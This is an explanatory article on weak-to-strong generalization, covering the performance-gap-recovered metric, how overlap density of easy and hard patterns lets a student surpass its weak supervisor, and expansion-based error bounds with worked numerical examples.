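# Choosing training examples for weak-to-strong generalization by overlap density

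## Background: training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained on labels from a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that supplied the labels. The labels contain mistakes, and nobody corrects them before training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue that the effect depends on overlap density, the share of training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use to work out the label, and a hard pattern, which only the stronger model can use. They used this idea to develop a method for choosing training data. Their work builds on an experimental setting that OpenAI researchers had introduced a year earlier, motivated by the problem of controlling very capable AI systems.

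### The problem behind the setting

Developers shape chatbots largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the behaviour they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) addresses what happens when raters no longer can. If a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, for example, a human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. People would then be weak supervisors of a stronger system, and their training signal would be full of errors.

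That situation is hard to study in advance, so Burns and colleagues built an analogy in which a small language model stands in for the human and a large one for the system that needs supervision. They hoped the small model would not have to teach the large one anything new. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal knowledge of whether the code follows instructions, and training on flawed labels might be enough to get the model to use it.

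### Three training runs and one ratio

The experiment needs a task with known correct answers, such as a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. It also needs two pretrained models, meaning models that have already learned from a large body of general data. Researchers then fine-tune them, which is to say they continue the training on the task at hand, in three separate runs:

1. They fine-tune the small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then predicts the answers for examples outside its own training set, and these predictions are the weak labels, or pseudolabels.
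2. They fine-tune the large model on those examples with the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the supervision is perfect.

For the text tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related examples (such as two answers to the same question) in the same half. They trained the supervisor on one half and used it to label the other. These weak labels were probabilities rather than hard labels. They then evaluated all three models on the same test set, using the true labels.

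To compare the runs, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

In one of their side experiments, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that identified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student was a classifier built on DINO, a much better network that had learned from images without any labels. The student scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's answers for 40,000 images and 74.9% when trained on the true answers. Training on AlexNet's answers therefore gave the student a gain of 7.6 points over AlexNet out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%.

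A second version of DINO had a higher PGR, 57.8%, even though its student reached only 60.7%, because its ceiling was lower, at 63.7%. PGR measures how far a student moved from its supervisor's accuracy toward its own ceiling, so it cannot rank students whose ceilings differ. It is also unreliable when the supervisor and ceiling are nearly level, because the denominator approaches zero. For this reason, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had to exclude four of its 25 datasets, on which all three models scored almost perfectly.

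In the main experiments, Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 text datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a person will prefer. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On the text tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the reward data, it was usually around 10%. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradict the weak label, raised the median PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

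These figures may be too optimistic as a forecast for human supervision. The large models had probably seen many of the tasks, in some form, in the human-written text they were pretrained on, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. They also had little chance to learn the mistakes small models make, whereas a future system trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a human would say, including the mistakes.

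EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student, and found a positive PGR on all 21 remaining datasets. Shin and colleagues later used the same two models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how others have applied weak-to-strong training to new tasks, combined several supervisors and looked for conditions that guarantee a gain. Weak-to-strong generalization has also become a test problem for automated research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset where people tuning earlier methods had reached 0.23, although one of the agents' leading methods brought no clear gain at production scale.

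### Rules in place of a weak model

Training on flawed labels long predates weak-to-strong generalization. In weak supervision, people who need a large labelled dataset write rules instead of labelling each example by hand. For a spam filter, one rule might mark every message that contains "subscribe to my channel" as spam, and another might mark very short messages as harmless. These rules are often wrong, and each covers only some messages. A label model uses the rules' agreements and conflicts to estimate how reliable each rule is, then combines their outputs into a single label for each example. A second model trains on these labels.

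The rule-based setting is similar enough to OpenAI's that Shin and colleagues ran their tests in both. In the rule-based setting, the weak supervisor is a label model called Snorkel, and the strong student is a four-layer neural network. The network is tiny compared with a language model, but it counts as strong because it uses the features of each example, while the label model uses only the rules' votes.

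### Why the student does not copy every mistake

It is not obvious that the student should outperform its supervisor, because training pushes it to match right and wrong labels equally. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would reproduce its supervisor's labels, including the errors, and PGR would be exactly 0. As EleutherAI put it, the effect depends on the student not being too good at its own training objective.

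Students copy some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if they share some mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the reward data often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the text tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding that point requires true labels, which the setting assumes are unavailable.

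Larger students unexpectedly agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors. Burns and colleagues suspected that the kind of error matters as well as the number, and tested this with artificial labels on a set of science questions. They kept the labels' accuracy fixed and changed only which labels were wrong.

When the wrong labels were random, the student ended up far more accurate than the labels it had learned from. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so they average out over many examples. When the errors came from a simpler classifier that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce them and gained very little. As an extreme case, Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's label in each question on the ordinary text tasks. This made the labels trivial to copy, and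 average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

How well the student does therefore depends on whether it can learn the truth more easily than the supervisor's mistakes, which the accuracy of the weak labels alone does not determine. Burns and colleagues proposed an explanation based on salience, that pretraining has already given the large model a clear internal representation of many tasks and that the supervisor's quirks are less prominent in it.

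Linear probing is one way to examine such representations. For each input, a neural network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. It computes its answer from the last layer's activations, which tend to be similar for inputs that the network treats as similar. To build a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network and trains only a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these activations. If the probe does well, the activations already contained the information it needed in an accessible form.

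On a subset of the text tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on true ones, the probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier for a probe to extract, which fits the salience account well.

Probing also takes much less compute than fine-tuning, and Burns and colleagues observed the same broad trends with both methods. Shin and colleagues relied on that observation and used linear probes in all their language-model experiments. This is reasonable for comparing training sets, but the "strong ceiling" in those experiments is the ceiling of a probe, and the ten-point difference above suggests that a fully fine-tuned model could often do better.

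Salience attributes the effect to what the student model already knew, but does little to explain why the effect is large on one dataset and small on another. Although Yao and colleagues regard pretraining as essential for language models, they acknowledge theoretical work in which a student surpasses its supervisor without pretraining.

### From the training method to the training data

Most attempts to improve on these results changed the training method but not the dataset, using a new loss function, a chain of models of intermediate size, or another round of labelling. Shin and colleagues instead held the method fixed and asked which examples make the gain possible and where to get more of them.

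Earlier attempts to select data mostly aimed to remove wrong labels. The natural tool is the confidence score, the probability a model assigns to the label it prefers, which ranges from 0.5 to 1 when there are two possible labels. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. EleutherAI trained a probe on the strong model's activations and dropped the 10% of examples where the probe's predictions differed most from the weak labels. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than those trained on the full set.

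These failures make sense if an example's usefulness depends on more than a correct label. The examples on which a weak supervisor is most confident are likely to be the simplest, and a student may learn little from them beyond what the supervisor can already do. In another experiment consistent with this, Burns and colleagues trained models on equally sized sets of correctly labeled examples and varied only their difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as the examples got harder, though small models got worse past a certain difficulty. A good training set for a strong student therefore needs labels the supervisor can get right and content the supervisor cannot fully use. According to Shin and colleagues, overlap points offer both.

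Shin, Cooper and colleagues, with Dyah Adila as a fourth author, first presented the idea at a 2024 ICML workshop on data-centric machine learning. In the abstract, they reported a gain of 2.4 points over random sampling on one benchmark dataset. Shin and colleagues posted the full paper in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025, and it appeared at the ICLR conference that year. The full paper's abstract omits this figure and emphasizes two things more: an algorithm for detecting overlap points, and a mathematical bound on how far the data selection can fall short of always drawing from the best source.

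## How overlap points let a student surpass its supervisor

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes a simple supervisor that labels a text's sentiment as positive if the text contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". Each word is an easy pattern, meaning that it predicts the sentiment and even this supervisor can use it.

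Suppose a film review reads, "Incredible. I bought a ticket for the next showing on my way out." The second sentence also shows that the reviewer liked the film, but the word rules cannot use it, while a large language model probably can. That makes the second sentence a hard pattern and the whole review an overlap point. The word "incredible" leads the supervisor to the right label, and a student trained on that label may learn to connect it with the second sentence too. The student could then judge a review that mentions only the second ticket, on which the supervisor would have to guess. Shin (2025) compares overlap points to a bridge for this reason in a blog post on the work, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens*.

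### The data model

Shin and colleagues turn this idea into a simple mathematical model. They represent each example as a list of numbers in two blocks:

$$x = [x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]$$

The easy block holds the features that the supervisor can learn to use, and the hard block holds those it cannot. A block of zeros means that the pattern is missing. This gives four kinds of example, shown here with invented reviews:

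| Kind of example | Representation | Film review |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap point | $[x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]$ | "Incredible. I bought a ticket for the next showing on my way out." |
| Easy-only point | $[x_{\text{easy}}, 0]$ | "An incredible film." |
| Hard-only point | $[0, x_{\text{hard}}]$ | "I bought a ticket for the next showing on my way out." |
| Neither pattern | $[0, 0]$ | "I saw this film on Tuesday." |

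Shin and colleagues mostly leave out examples with neither pattern, for simplicity. They make three assumptions about the rest:

- **A1.** The features of every example split into an easy block and a hard block.
- **A2.** The supervisor has no access to the hard block. Its prediction for $[x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]$ is the same as its prediction for $[x_{\text{easy}}, 0]$.
- **A3.** The supervisor makes far fewer errors when the easy pattern is present than when it is absent, or $\varepsilon_1 \ll \varepsilon_2$.

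Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the supervisor's error rate on easy-only and overlap points, and $\varepsilon_2$ is its error rate on all other examples. The supervisor has no usable features for those other examples, so it can only guess, and $\varepsilon_2$ is about 0.5 when the two labels are equally common.

A2 defines "hard" relative to a particular supervisor. A small language model might well understand the remark about the second ticket. The remark would then be an easy pattern, and the review would no longer be an overlap point. Overlap density therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the dataset.

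A2 also treats the supervisor as if it saw only half the input, whereas a real weak model usually receives the same input as the strong one and makes less use of it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses the same division into easy-only, hard-only and "both-signal" data, but gives the supervisor the full input. The setup is motivated by images, where a dog's face might be an easy signal and its tail a hard one, because the tail takes up little of the picture or appears in few pictures. In the paper's model, each example has three patches, two that carry signals about the class and one that is noise.

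Oh and colleagues use a linear supervisor, meaning that it adds up weighted features. A hard signal can appear with a positive or a negative sign, and both versions indicate the same class. Whatever weight the supervisor gives the signal, the two versions push its answer in opposite directions, so the signal doesn't help on average. Oh and colleagues prove that any such supervisor is wrong on exactly half of hard-only data. Their student has a second layer and can use separate filters for the two versions. They show that two filters per class are enough to classify every example correctly. Shin and colleagues assume that the supervisor fails on hard-only points and that the student can use the hard pattern. In Oh and colleagues' model, both facts follow from the design of the two networks.

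### From weak labels to the hard pattern

The supervisor labels most overlap points correctly because they contain the easy pattern. They also contain the hard pattern, so across many of these points the hard features correlate with the correct label, and the student can learn that relationship.

The other examples cannot teach the student the hard pattern. Easy-only points have reliable labels but do not contain it, and the labels on hard-only points are close to random. Shin and colleagues conclude that the number of overlap points, not the size of the whole dataset, determines how well the student can learn the hard pattern.

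Suppose a dataset contains 400 easy-only points, 300 overlap points and 300 hard-only points. The supervisor's error rate is $\varepsilon_1 = 0.05$ on the 700 easy-only and overlap points and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.5$ on the 300 hard-only points. It labels 665 of those 700 points and 150 of those 300 correctly, so its overall accuracy is 81.5%.

Only 600 of the examples matter for learning the hard pattern. The overlap points have 285 right labels and 15 wrong ones, which is strong evidence of what the pattern means. The hard-only points have 150 right labels and 150 wrong ones, which cancel out.

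If the student learns the hard pattern well enough to get 95% of hard-only points right, and does as well as the supervisor on everything else, it will score 95% on test data with the same mix of examples. The gain of 13.5 percentage points comes entirely from the hard-only points, which make up 30% of the data and on which accuracy rises by 45 points. Shin and colleagues calculate the gain in the same way, multiplying the share of hard-only points by the fall in the error rate on them. Although hard-only points are of little use for training, most of the benefit in testing appears on them. On a test set without any, the student could improve on the supervisor only by correcting its errors on the other points, of which it gets 5% wrong.

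What happens if overlap points are scarce? Replacing 270 of them with easy-only points leaves the supervisor's accuracy unchanged, since 700 examples still contain the easy pattern. The table gives the expected number of labels of each kind:

| Kind of example | With 300 overlap points | With 30 overlap points |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | 380 right, 20 wrong | 636.5 right, 33.5 wrong |
| Overlap | 285 right, 15 wrong | 28.5 right, 1.5 wrong |
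| Hard-only | 150 right, 150 wrong | 150 right, 150 wrong |
| All examples | 815 right, 185 wrong | 815 right, 185 wrong |

Among the overlap points, right labels now outnumber wrong ones by 27 instead of 270. The hard-only labels split evenly on average, but in any one dataset, chance typically puts the right labels ahead or behind by about 17. A gap of 17 hardly affects a surplus of 270, but it can cancel much of a surplus of 27. In about 6% of datasets with the smaller surplus, wrong labels would outnumber right ones across all examples with the hard pattern. The problem gets worse when a pattern is spread over many features, because each one can separately line up with the labels by chance.

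Someone who checked only the accuracy of the weak labels would see no difference between the two datasets.

### Two things the count leaves out

The count measures how much evidence about the hard pattern the labels contain, but the student may not use it. Under A2, the weak labels depend on the easy features alone, so a student could fit every label by copying the supervisor's rule. Lang and colleagues give an example with their two word rules, which look for "incredible" and "horrible" and abstain when neither appears. A student that uses only word counts can put all its weight on those two words, match the weak labels perfectly, and learn nothing more. A linear probe on SentenceBERT, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its content, does better. It is more accurate than the rules on texts that contain one of the words, and does reasonably well on texts that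 contain neither. Having many overlap points is therefore not enough, because whether gradient descent (the usual training procedure) finds the hard pattern also depends on the student and on how long it trains.

Shin and colleagues also treat the supervisor's mistakes as random in this count, relying on earlier work showing that models can learn a pattern despite noisy labels. Lang and colleagues object that a weaker model is a fixed function of its input, so it gets certain examples wrong every time rather than corrupting labels at random.

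This matters for overlap points if the mistakes are connected to the hard pattern. If the 15 wrongly labelled overlap points in the first dataset were all sarcastic reviews like "Incredible. I checked my watch every ten minutes," the supervisor would label them all positive, and the student might learn that checking one's watch is a sign of enjoyment. The average error rate would still be 5%. For the mistakes to average out, they must be unrelated to the hard features among examples with the same true label, though they don't have to be random in every respect.

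Co-training is an older method based on a similar idea. Two classifiers use different parts of each example and learn from each other's labels. Lang and colleagues show that one of their theorems generalizes an early result about co-training. In the overlap account, the two parts are the easy and hard patterns, only some examples contain both, and labels pass only from supervisor to student.

### Experiments on artificial data

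Shin and colleagues tested the mechanism on synthetic data as well as on real datasets, so that they knew which patterns each example contained. They gave every example 20 easy features and 20 hard ones. For overlap points in one class, they drew an average value for each feature at random, and for the other class they reversed the signs. They added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance $c = 5$, a standard deviation of about 2.2, to each feature. Easy-only points had averages of zero for the hard features, and hard-only points had averages of zero for the easy features, but every feature still contained noise.

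The supervisor and the student were both logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each class. The researchers set the 20 hard features to zero in the supervisor's input, so the student was "strong" only because it could use those features. It had no pretraining and no larger network, so the experiment tests the overlap mechanism separately from the explanation that a strong student draws on what it already knows.

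Shin and colleagues fixed the number of easy-only and hard-only points at 100 each and added overlap points five at a time. They trained the student on the overlap points alone, as if a perfect detector had picked them out. They then measured accuracy separately on each kind of test point:

- **Hard-only points.** The supervisor performed at chance level, and the student made its largest gains here.
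- **Easy-only points.** The student began below the supervisor and gradually approached its accuracy.
- **Overlap points.** The student again began below the supervisor but eventually overtook it, since it could use both patterns.

Overall, the student did poorly with very few overlap points, improved rapidly as their number grew, and then approached the strong ceiling. The overlap ratio went up to about 0.3, or roughly 86 overlap points alongside the 200 others. Shin and colleagues look for the same three stages on real datasets.

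The paper attributes the student's poor start to errors in the weak labels. The small training set seems at least as likely a cause, because a logistic regression with 40 noisy features cannot learn much from five or ten examples, even if every label is correct. Since the student trained only on overlap points, each increase in overlap density also gave it more training data. The experiment therefore shows that additional overlap points help, but it does not show the effect of raising their share while keeping the training set the same size.

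Two further experiments help rule out the possibility that adding any kind of data would have worked. In one, Shin and colleagues trained the student only on easy-only points, adding five at a time while keeping 100 hard-only and 10 overlap points in the pool. The student's accuracy on hard-only test points did not improve. In the other, they trained it only on hard-only points and kept 100 easy-only and 10 overlap points in the pool. This also produced no weak-to-strong generalization, because the labels were too unreliable.

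These negative results follow almost directly from how the data was built. The hard block of an easy-only point contains only noise, so no student could learn the hard pattern from it. On a hard-only point, the supervisor bases its label on noise in the easy block, so the label is unrelated to the truth. The two experiments are still a useful check on the reasoning.

The positive result is more informative because the student could have fitted the weak labels using the easy features alone, yet it also learned to use the hard ones. In a small, noisy sample, both sets of features help predict the label, so logistic regression gives weight to both. This might not hold with far more overlap points than the experiment uses. With an unlimited supply, the best possible fit to the weak labels would be the supervisor's own rule, which gives the hard features no weight.

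The artificial data were favourable in two other ways. The noise in the easy block was independent of the noise in the hard block, so the supervisor's mistakes on overlap points were unrelated to the hard features, unlike the mistakes on sarcastic reviews. The hard pattern also had the same average values in overlap points as in hard-only points, so what the student learned about it from one applied directly to the other. The experiments show that the mechanism works under these conditions, but not how often real data meet them.

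### Patterns in real text

Real data are not divided into blocks of easy and hard features, which Shin acknowledges are "not easily defined" outside the artificial setting. A large language model may represent a film review with thousands of activations, and nobody has marked which of them reflect the word "incredible" and which reflect the second ticket. A single activation could reflect both. Shin and colleagues therefore infer which patterns an example contains from the supervisor's confidence and the example's similarity to others.

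The hard pattern may also differ between overlap points and hard-only points. People who write "incredible" may tend to express enthusiasm directly, while people who avoid such words may be more understated or ironic. A student trained on the first group's writing would then have learned only part of what it needs for the second's.

Real difficulty also comes in more than two levels. The word rules fail on the review "Far from incredible", but a small language model might interpret it correctly most of the time. The remark about the second ticket might be harder for that model, and a joke that depends on knowing the director's earlier films harder still. Under A2, the supervisor cannot use a hard pattern at all, so the assumption excludes patterns that it can use some of the time. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is probably more complex in realistic settings, and they list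 multiple levels of difficulty as future work.

More levels could make the student's task much harder. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that language models trained on easier data do not consistently do well on harder data, or vice versa. The pattern was similar across model families and sizes, which suggests that the cause lies in the data. The study does not test the overlap mechanism directly, because it compares difficulty between examples, while overlap density concerns the patterns within each one. But if learning carries over poorly between levels, overlap points that combine the easiest pattern with a slightly harder one may do little for the most difficult examples. A student might need overlap points that connect each level to the next, and a single figure for overlap density would not show whether any of those connections were missing.

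## The error bound based on expansion

Besides counting labels, Shin and colleagues give a theorem that bounds the student's error on hard-only points. They adapt it from Lang and colleagues, whose theory depends on which examples are similar and whether the student treats similar examples alike.

### Paraphrases as neighbours

Lang and colleagues give the example of a negative review that ends, "Watching it was an incredible burden." Their word rules label the review positive because it contains "incredible." If a paraphrase uses "a horrible burden" instead, the rules correctly label it negative. A student that gives both versions the same answer cannot match both labels. If most of the review's paraphrases have correct labels, such a student fits the labels best by classifying the whole group as negative, including the review that the rules mislabeled.

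The general theory starts with a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$, the set of examples that count as similar to $x$. It might contain every fluent paraphrase of $x$, or every text whose activations lie within a certain distance of those of $x$. The theorems hold for any symmetric choice of neighbourhood, meaning that if $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$, then $x$ is also a neighbour of $x'$.

A classifier is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if it gives at most a fraction $\eta$ of $x$'s neighbours a different label from $x$. Earlier theories mostly required $\eta = 0$, which ordinary classifiers rarely achieve. Lang and colleagues require only that a classifier be consistent on average. For example, if a classifier gives different labels to 1% of random pairs of neighbours, it is 0.2-robust on at least 95% of examples.

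Within each true class, the supervisor's labels divide the examples into three sets:

- $S^{\text{good}}$, which the supervisor labels correctly.
- $S^{\text{bad}}$, which it labels incorrectly.
- $T$, on which it abstains.

A student can improve on its supervisor in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, it makes fewer errors than the supervisor on the examples the supervisor labelled. In coverage expansion, it does well on the examples the supervisor left unlabelled.

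### What expansion means

Expansion is a property of the data that makes both improvements possible. For two regions $A$ and $B$, the data satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion if every subset $U$ of $B$ with $\mathbb{P}(U \mid B) > q$ also satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,\mathbb{P}(U \mid B)$$

The condition means that any large enough part of $B$ has neighbours covering a good part of $A$. For example, if $c = 0.9$, any 90% of $B$ has neighbours that cover more than 81% of $A$. The condition ignores subsets below the threshold $q$, so a higher $q$ makes it easier to satisfy and may allow a larger $c$. If the condition applies to the whole of $B$, $c$ cannot be more than 1, because neighbours cannot cover more than all of $A$.

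The theorems need only certain subsets to expand, such as the points in $B$ that a possible student gets right. When $\eta$ is above zero, they also need a stronger property called robust expansion, which means that a subset's neighbours still cover enough of $A$ no matter which share $\eta$ of the links between neighbours is removed. The guarantee then does not depend on a few links between points that the student answers differently.

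### From overlap points to hard-only points

Shin and colleagues apply this to the overlap mechanism by choosing the two regions. $B$ is the set of overlap points that the supervisor labels correctly, and $A$ is the set of hard-only points that it labels incorrectly, both from the same true class. They assume that $B$ expands to $A$. Their Theorem 4.1 then gives this limit on the student's error on hard-only points:

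$$\text{error} \le d_{\text{hard}} + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1 - d_{\text{overlap}} - r)$$

Here $\varepsilon_2$ is the supervisor's error rate on hard-only points, and $d_{\text{hard}}$ is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor on those points. $d_{\text{overlap}}$ is how often the two disagree on the correctly labelled overlap points, and $r$ is the fraction of those overlap points where the student is not robust.

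Suppose there are 1,000 hard-only points in a class and the supervisor mislabels 400 of them, so $\varepsilon_2 = 0.4$. The student disagrees with the supervisor on 400 hard-only points, though not necessarily the same 400, so $d_{\text{hard}} = 0.4$. Let $d_{\text{overlap}} = 0.05$, $r = 0.05$ and $c = 0.9$. The proof then works as follows:

1. On a correctly labelled overlap point, a student that disagrees with the supervisor is wrong. The student is therefore wrong on 5% of these points and not robust on another 5% at most, which leaves at least 90% where it is both correct and robust.
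2. By expansion, the neighbours of that 90% include at least 81% of the mislabelled hard-only points, or 324 of the 400. The student gives these neighbours the same label as the overlap points, and since they belong to the same class, the label is correct.
3. Each of the 324 corrections is a disagreement with the supervisor. The student disagrees on 400 points in total, so at most 76 disagreements remain. In the worst case, these are all points that the supervisor had right and the student gets wrong.
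4. The student may also repeat the supervisor's mistake on the 76 mislabelled points that expansion did not reach. That makes at most 152 errors in 1,000, or 15.2%.

The factor of 2 in the formula comes from the last two steps. Each guaranteed correction removes one of the supervisor's errors and also accounts for a disagreement that might otherwise have been a new error.

The result depends heavily on $c$. With everything else unchanged, the guarantees are:

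| $c$ | Mislabelled points the student must correct | Mislabelled points it may still get wrong | New errors it may make | Limit on its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 324 | 76 | 76 | 15.2% |
| 0.7 | 252 | 148 | 148 | 29.6% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 220 | 220 | 44.0% |

A student that copied every label would have an error of 40%, so the guarantee is useful only if $c$ is above about 0.56. At $c = 0.5$, the student might still do much better than its supervisor, but the theorem does not rule out that it could do worse.

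The same argument explains why a student that meets the theorem's conditions cannot be a perfect copy of its supervisor. A copy would label the overlap points in $B$ correctly and the hard-only points in $A$ incorrectly. Many points in $A$ are neighbours of points in $B$, so the copy would often label similar examples differently, violating the robustness condition.

### When the supervisor abstains

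Shin and colleagues also prove a result for hard-only points that the supervisor left unlabelled. Expansion now runs the other way, from the unlabelled hard-only points to the correctly labelled overlap points. If a robust student made many mistakes on the unlabelled points, it would make mistakes on their overlap neighbours too, and those would appear as disagreements with the supervisor. The student's error on the unlabelled hard-only points is therefore at most

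$$r_T + \max\left(q,\ \frac{d}{c(1-\varepsilon_1)}\right)$$

where $r_T$ is the share of those points at which the student is not robust, $d$ is its disagreement with the supervisor on all labelled overlap points, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the supervisor's error rate on them. If $r_T$, $d$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are all 0.05 and $c = 0.9$, the limit is about 11%, provided that $q$ is below 0.058. Fairly small groups of hard-only points must therefore have enough overlap neighbours, whereas in the previous example only very large groups of overlap points had to expand. The theorem as stated assumes expansion to all correctly labelled points, but the proof requires the neighbours to be overlap points in particular.

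This second theorem suits the simplest version of the data model better. In that version, the easy block of every hard-only point is all zeros, so a supervisor with a fixed rule gives all these points the same label. Its error rate on them is 0% in one class and 100% in the other, but the correction theorem assumes at most 50% in each class. Noise in the easy block, as in the synthetic experiments, can bring both rates close to 50%. A supervisor that abstains avoids the problem.

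### Where overlap density enters

Shin and colleagues' abstract describes a theoretical result showing that the benefit "is a function of the overlap density". Later they write, more modestly, that the theorem "largely follows" from Lang and colleagues' framework and that the overlap mechanism is consistent with it. The mathematics better supports this later description.

The bound does not include the share of overlap points. Every term describes what happens within a region, such as the error rate among hard-only points or the disagreement rate among correctly labelled overlap points, regardless of the region's size. The share of hard-only points is needed afterwards, to convert the gain on those points into a gain on the whole dataset. In the appendix, the share of overlap points appears only in a formula for the error of a student that copies its supervisor.

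For a given student, density could therefore matter only through $c$, and $c$ need not change when density does. The two earlier datasets had 300 and 30 overlap points. If the 30 represent the same mix of reviews as the 300, any given fraction of either group has the same coverage of the hard-only region. When $\eta = 0$, the two datasets then have the same $c$ and the same bound. The 30 points give weaker evidence because they are a smaller sample, but the theorem describes the distribution that the data come from, so it has no term for sample size.

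More overlap points could increase $c$ if they included new kinds of example. If every existing overlap point is about buying a second ticket, adding reviews that praise the film and describe the audience's applause could connect the overlap region to hard-only reviews that mention applause. Adding the same number of reviews about second tickets would raise the density just as much without connecting the region to those hard-only reviews, so the increase in $c$ would come from variety rather than density.

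When $\eta$ is above zero, extra density can even lower $c$. An overlap point may have both overlap and hard-only neighbours, and robust expansion allows a share $\eta$ of all links to be lost. As overlap points become more common, links to hard-only points make up a smaller share of all links, so the same allowance can remove more of them. This effect comes from the definition and is no reason to expect worse training results, but it shows that the bound does not imply that more overlap is better.

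Density could also change the student, for example by making it robust where a student with less data would not be. The theorem takes the student's disagreement and robustness as given, so it does not cover how the training data affects them. Oh and colleagues, by contrast, analyse gradient descent and require a sufficiently large share of both-signal data.

### How much robustness assumes

The theorem holds for any classifier that meets its conditions, whether or not it was trained on weak labels. It does not show that training would produce such a classifier, and the robustness condition is especially hard to meet.

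In the review about the second ticket, removing the first word, "Incredible", turns this overlap point into a hard-only point, so the two versions are natural neighbours for the theorem. A student that had learned only the word rule would have no evidence without that word, and its answer might change, so a student that reliably gives both versions the same correct answer must already be using the second sentence. Assuming that the student is robust across such neighbours therefore comes close to assuming that it has learned the hard pattern.

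The theorem is still informative because it shows how consistency on some examples leads to accuracy on others, and how much accuracy is lost when consistency or coverage is incomplete. The assumption is also easier to accept if similarity is defined more broadly. A pretrained network may give similar activations to two reviews that describe the same behaviour, and a simple classifier built on those activations would then tend to give them the same label. In that case, the student's pretraining would explain much of weak-to-strong generalization.

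Lang and colleagues suggest choosing neighbourhoods and a type of student for which expansion holds, then training the student to fit the weak labels while staying as robust as possible. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, had already studied training that penalizes a model for changing its answer between neighbours. Shin and colleagues add no such penalty when they fit their students to the weak labels.

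*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) calls existing theory "primarily post hoc and descriptive rather than prescriptive". The paper deals with models that judge individual steps of biological reasoning, where correct labels are expensive. Its version of the theory gives each weak label a probability of being right instead of placing it in a good or a bad set. This lets more reliable labels count for more, but the bound still assumes a form of expansion and accurate probabilities.

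### Attempts to measure expansion

Expansion is hard to check because $c$ depends on the worst case among a huge number of subsets. Checking it exactly is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Lang and colleagues reduce the problem by considering only subsets that the student could produce. They prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion over these subsets, but finding the worst of them remains impractical.

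A dataset may also contain hardly any neighbours. Two reviewers seldom paraphrase each other's reviews, even if the possible reviews include countless paraphrases of each. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with BigGAN, an image generator, because they could search all its possible outputs. They found correctly classified images close to misclassified ones, but the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much farther away. A low count of neighbours in a training set is therefore poor evidence that expansion fails.

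Lang and colleagues dealt with this by generating neighbours for film reviews from IMDb, only 6% of which were covered by the word rules. For each mislabelled review, they generated a paraphrase without the misleading word and had GPT-4 rewrite it to include the correct word. A classifier trained on true labels checked that the sentiment had stayed the same. They then compared the accuracy of the student, the SentenceBERT probe, on these rewritten reviews with its accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. They trained the student five times on different random subsets and used the lowest ratio as their estimate of $c$.

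The table shows the results for reviews that the rules labelled, with the student's figures taken from the worst of the five runs:

| True sentiment | Estimated $c$ | Supervisor's error | Student's disagreement with supervisor | Calculated bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
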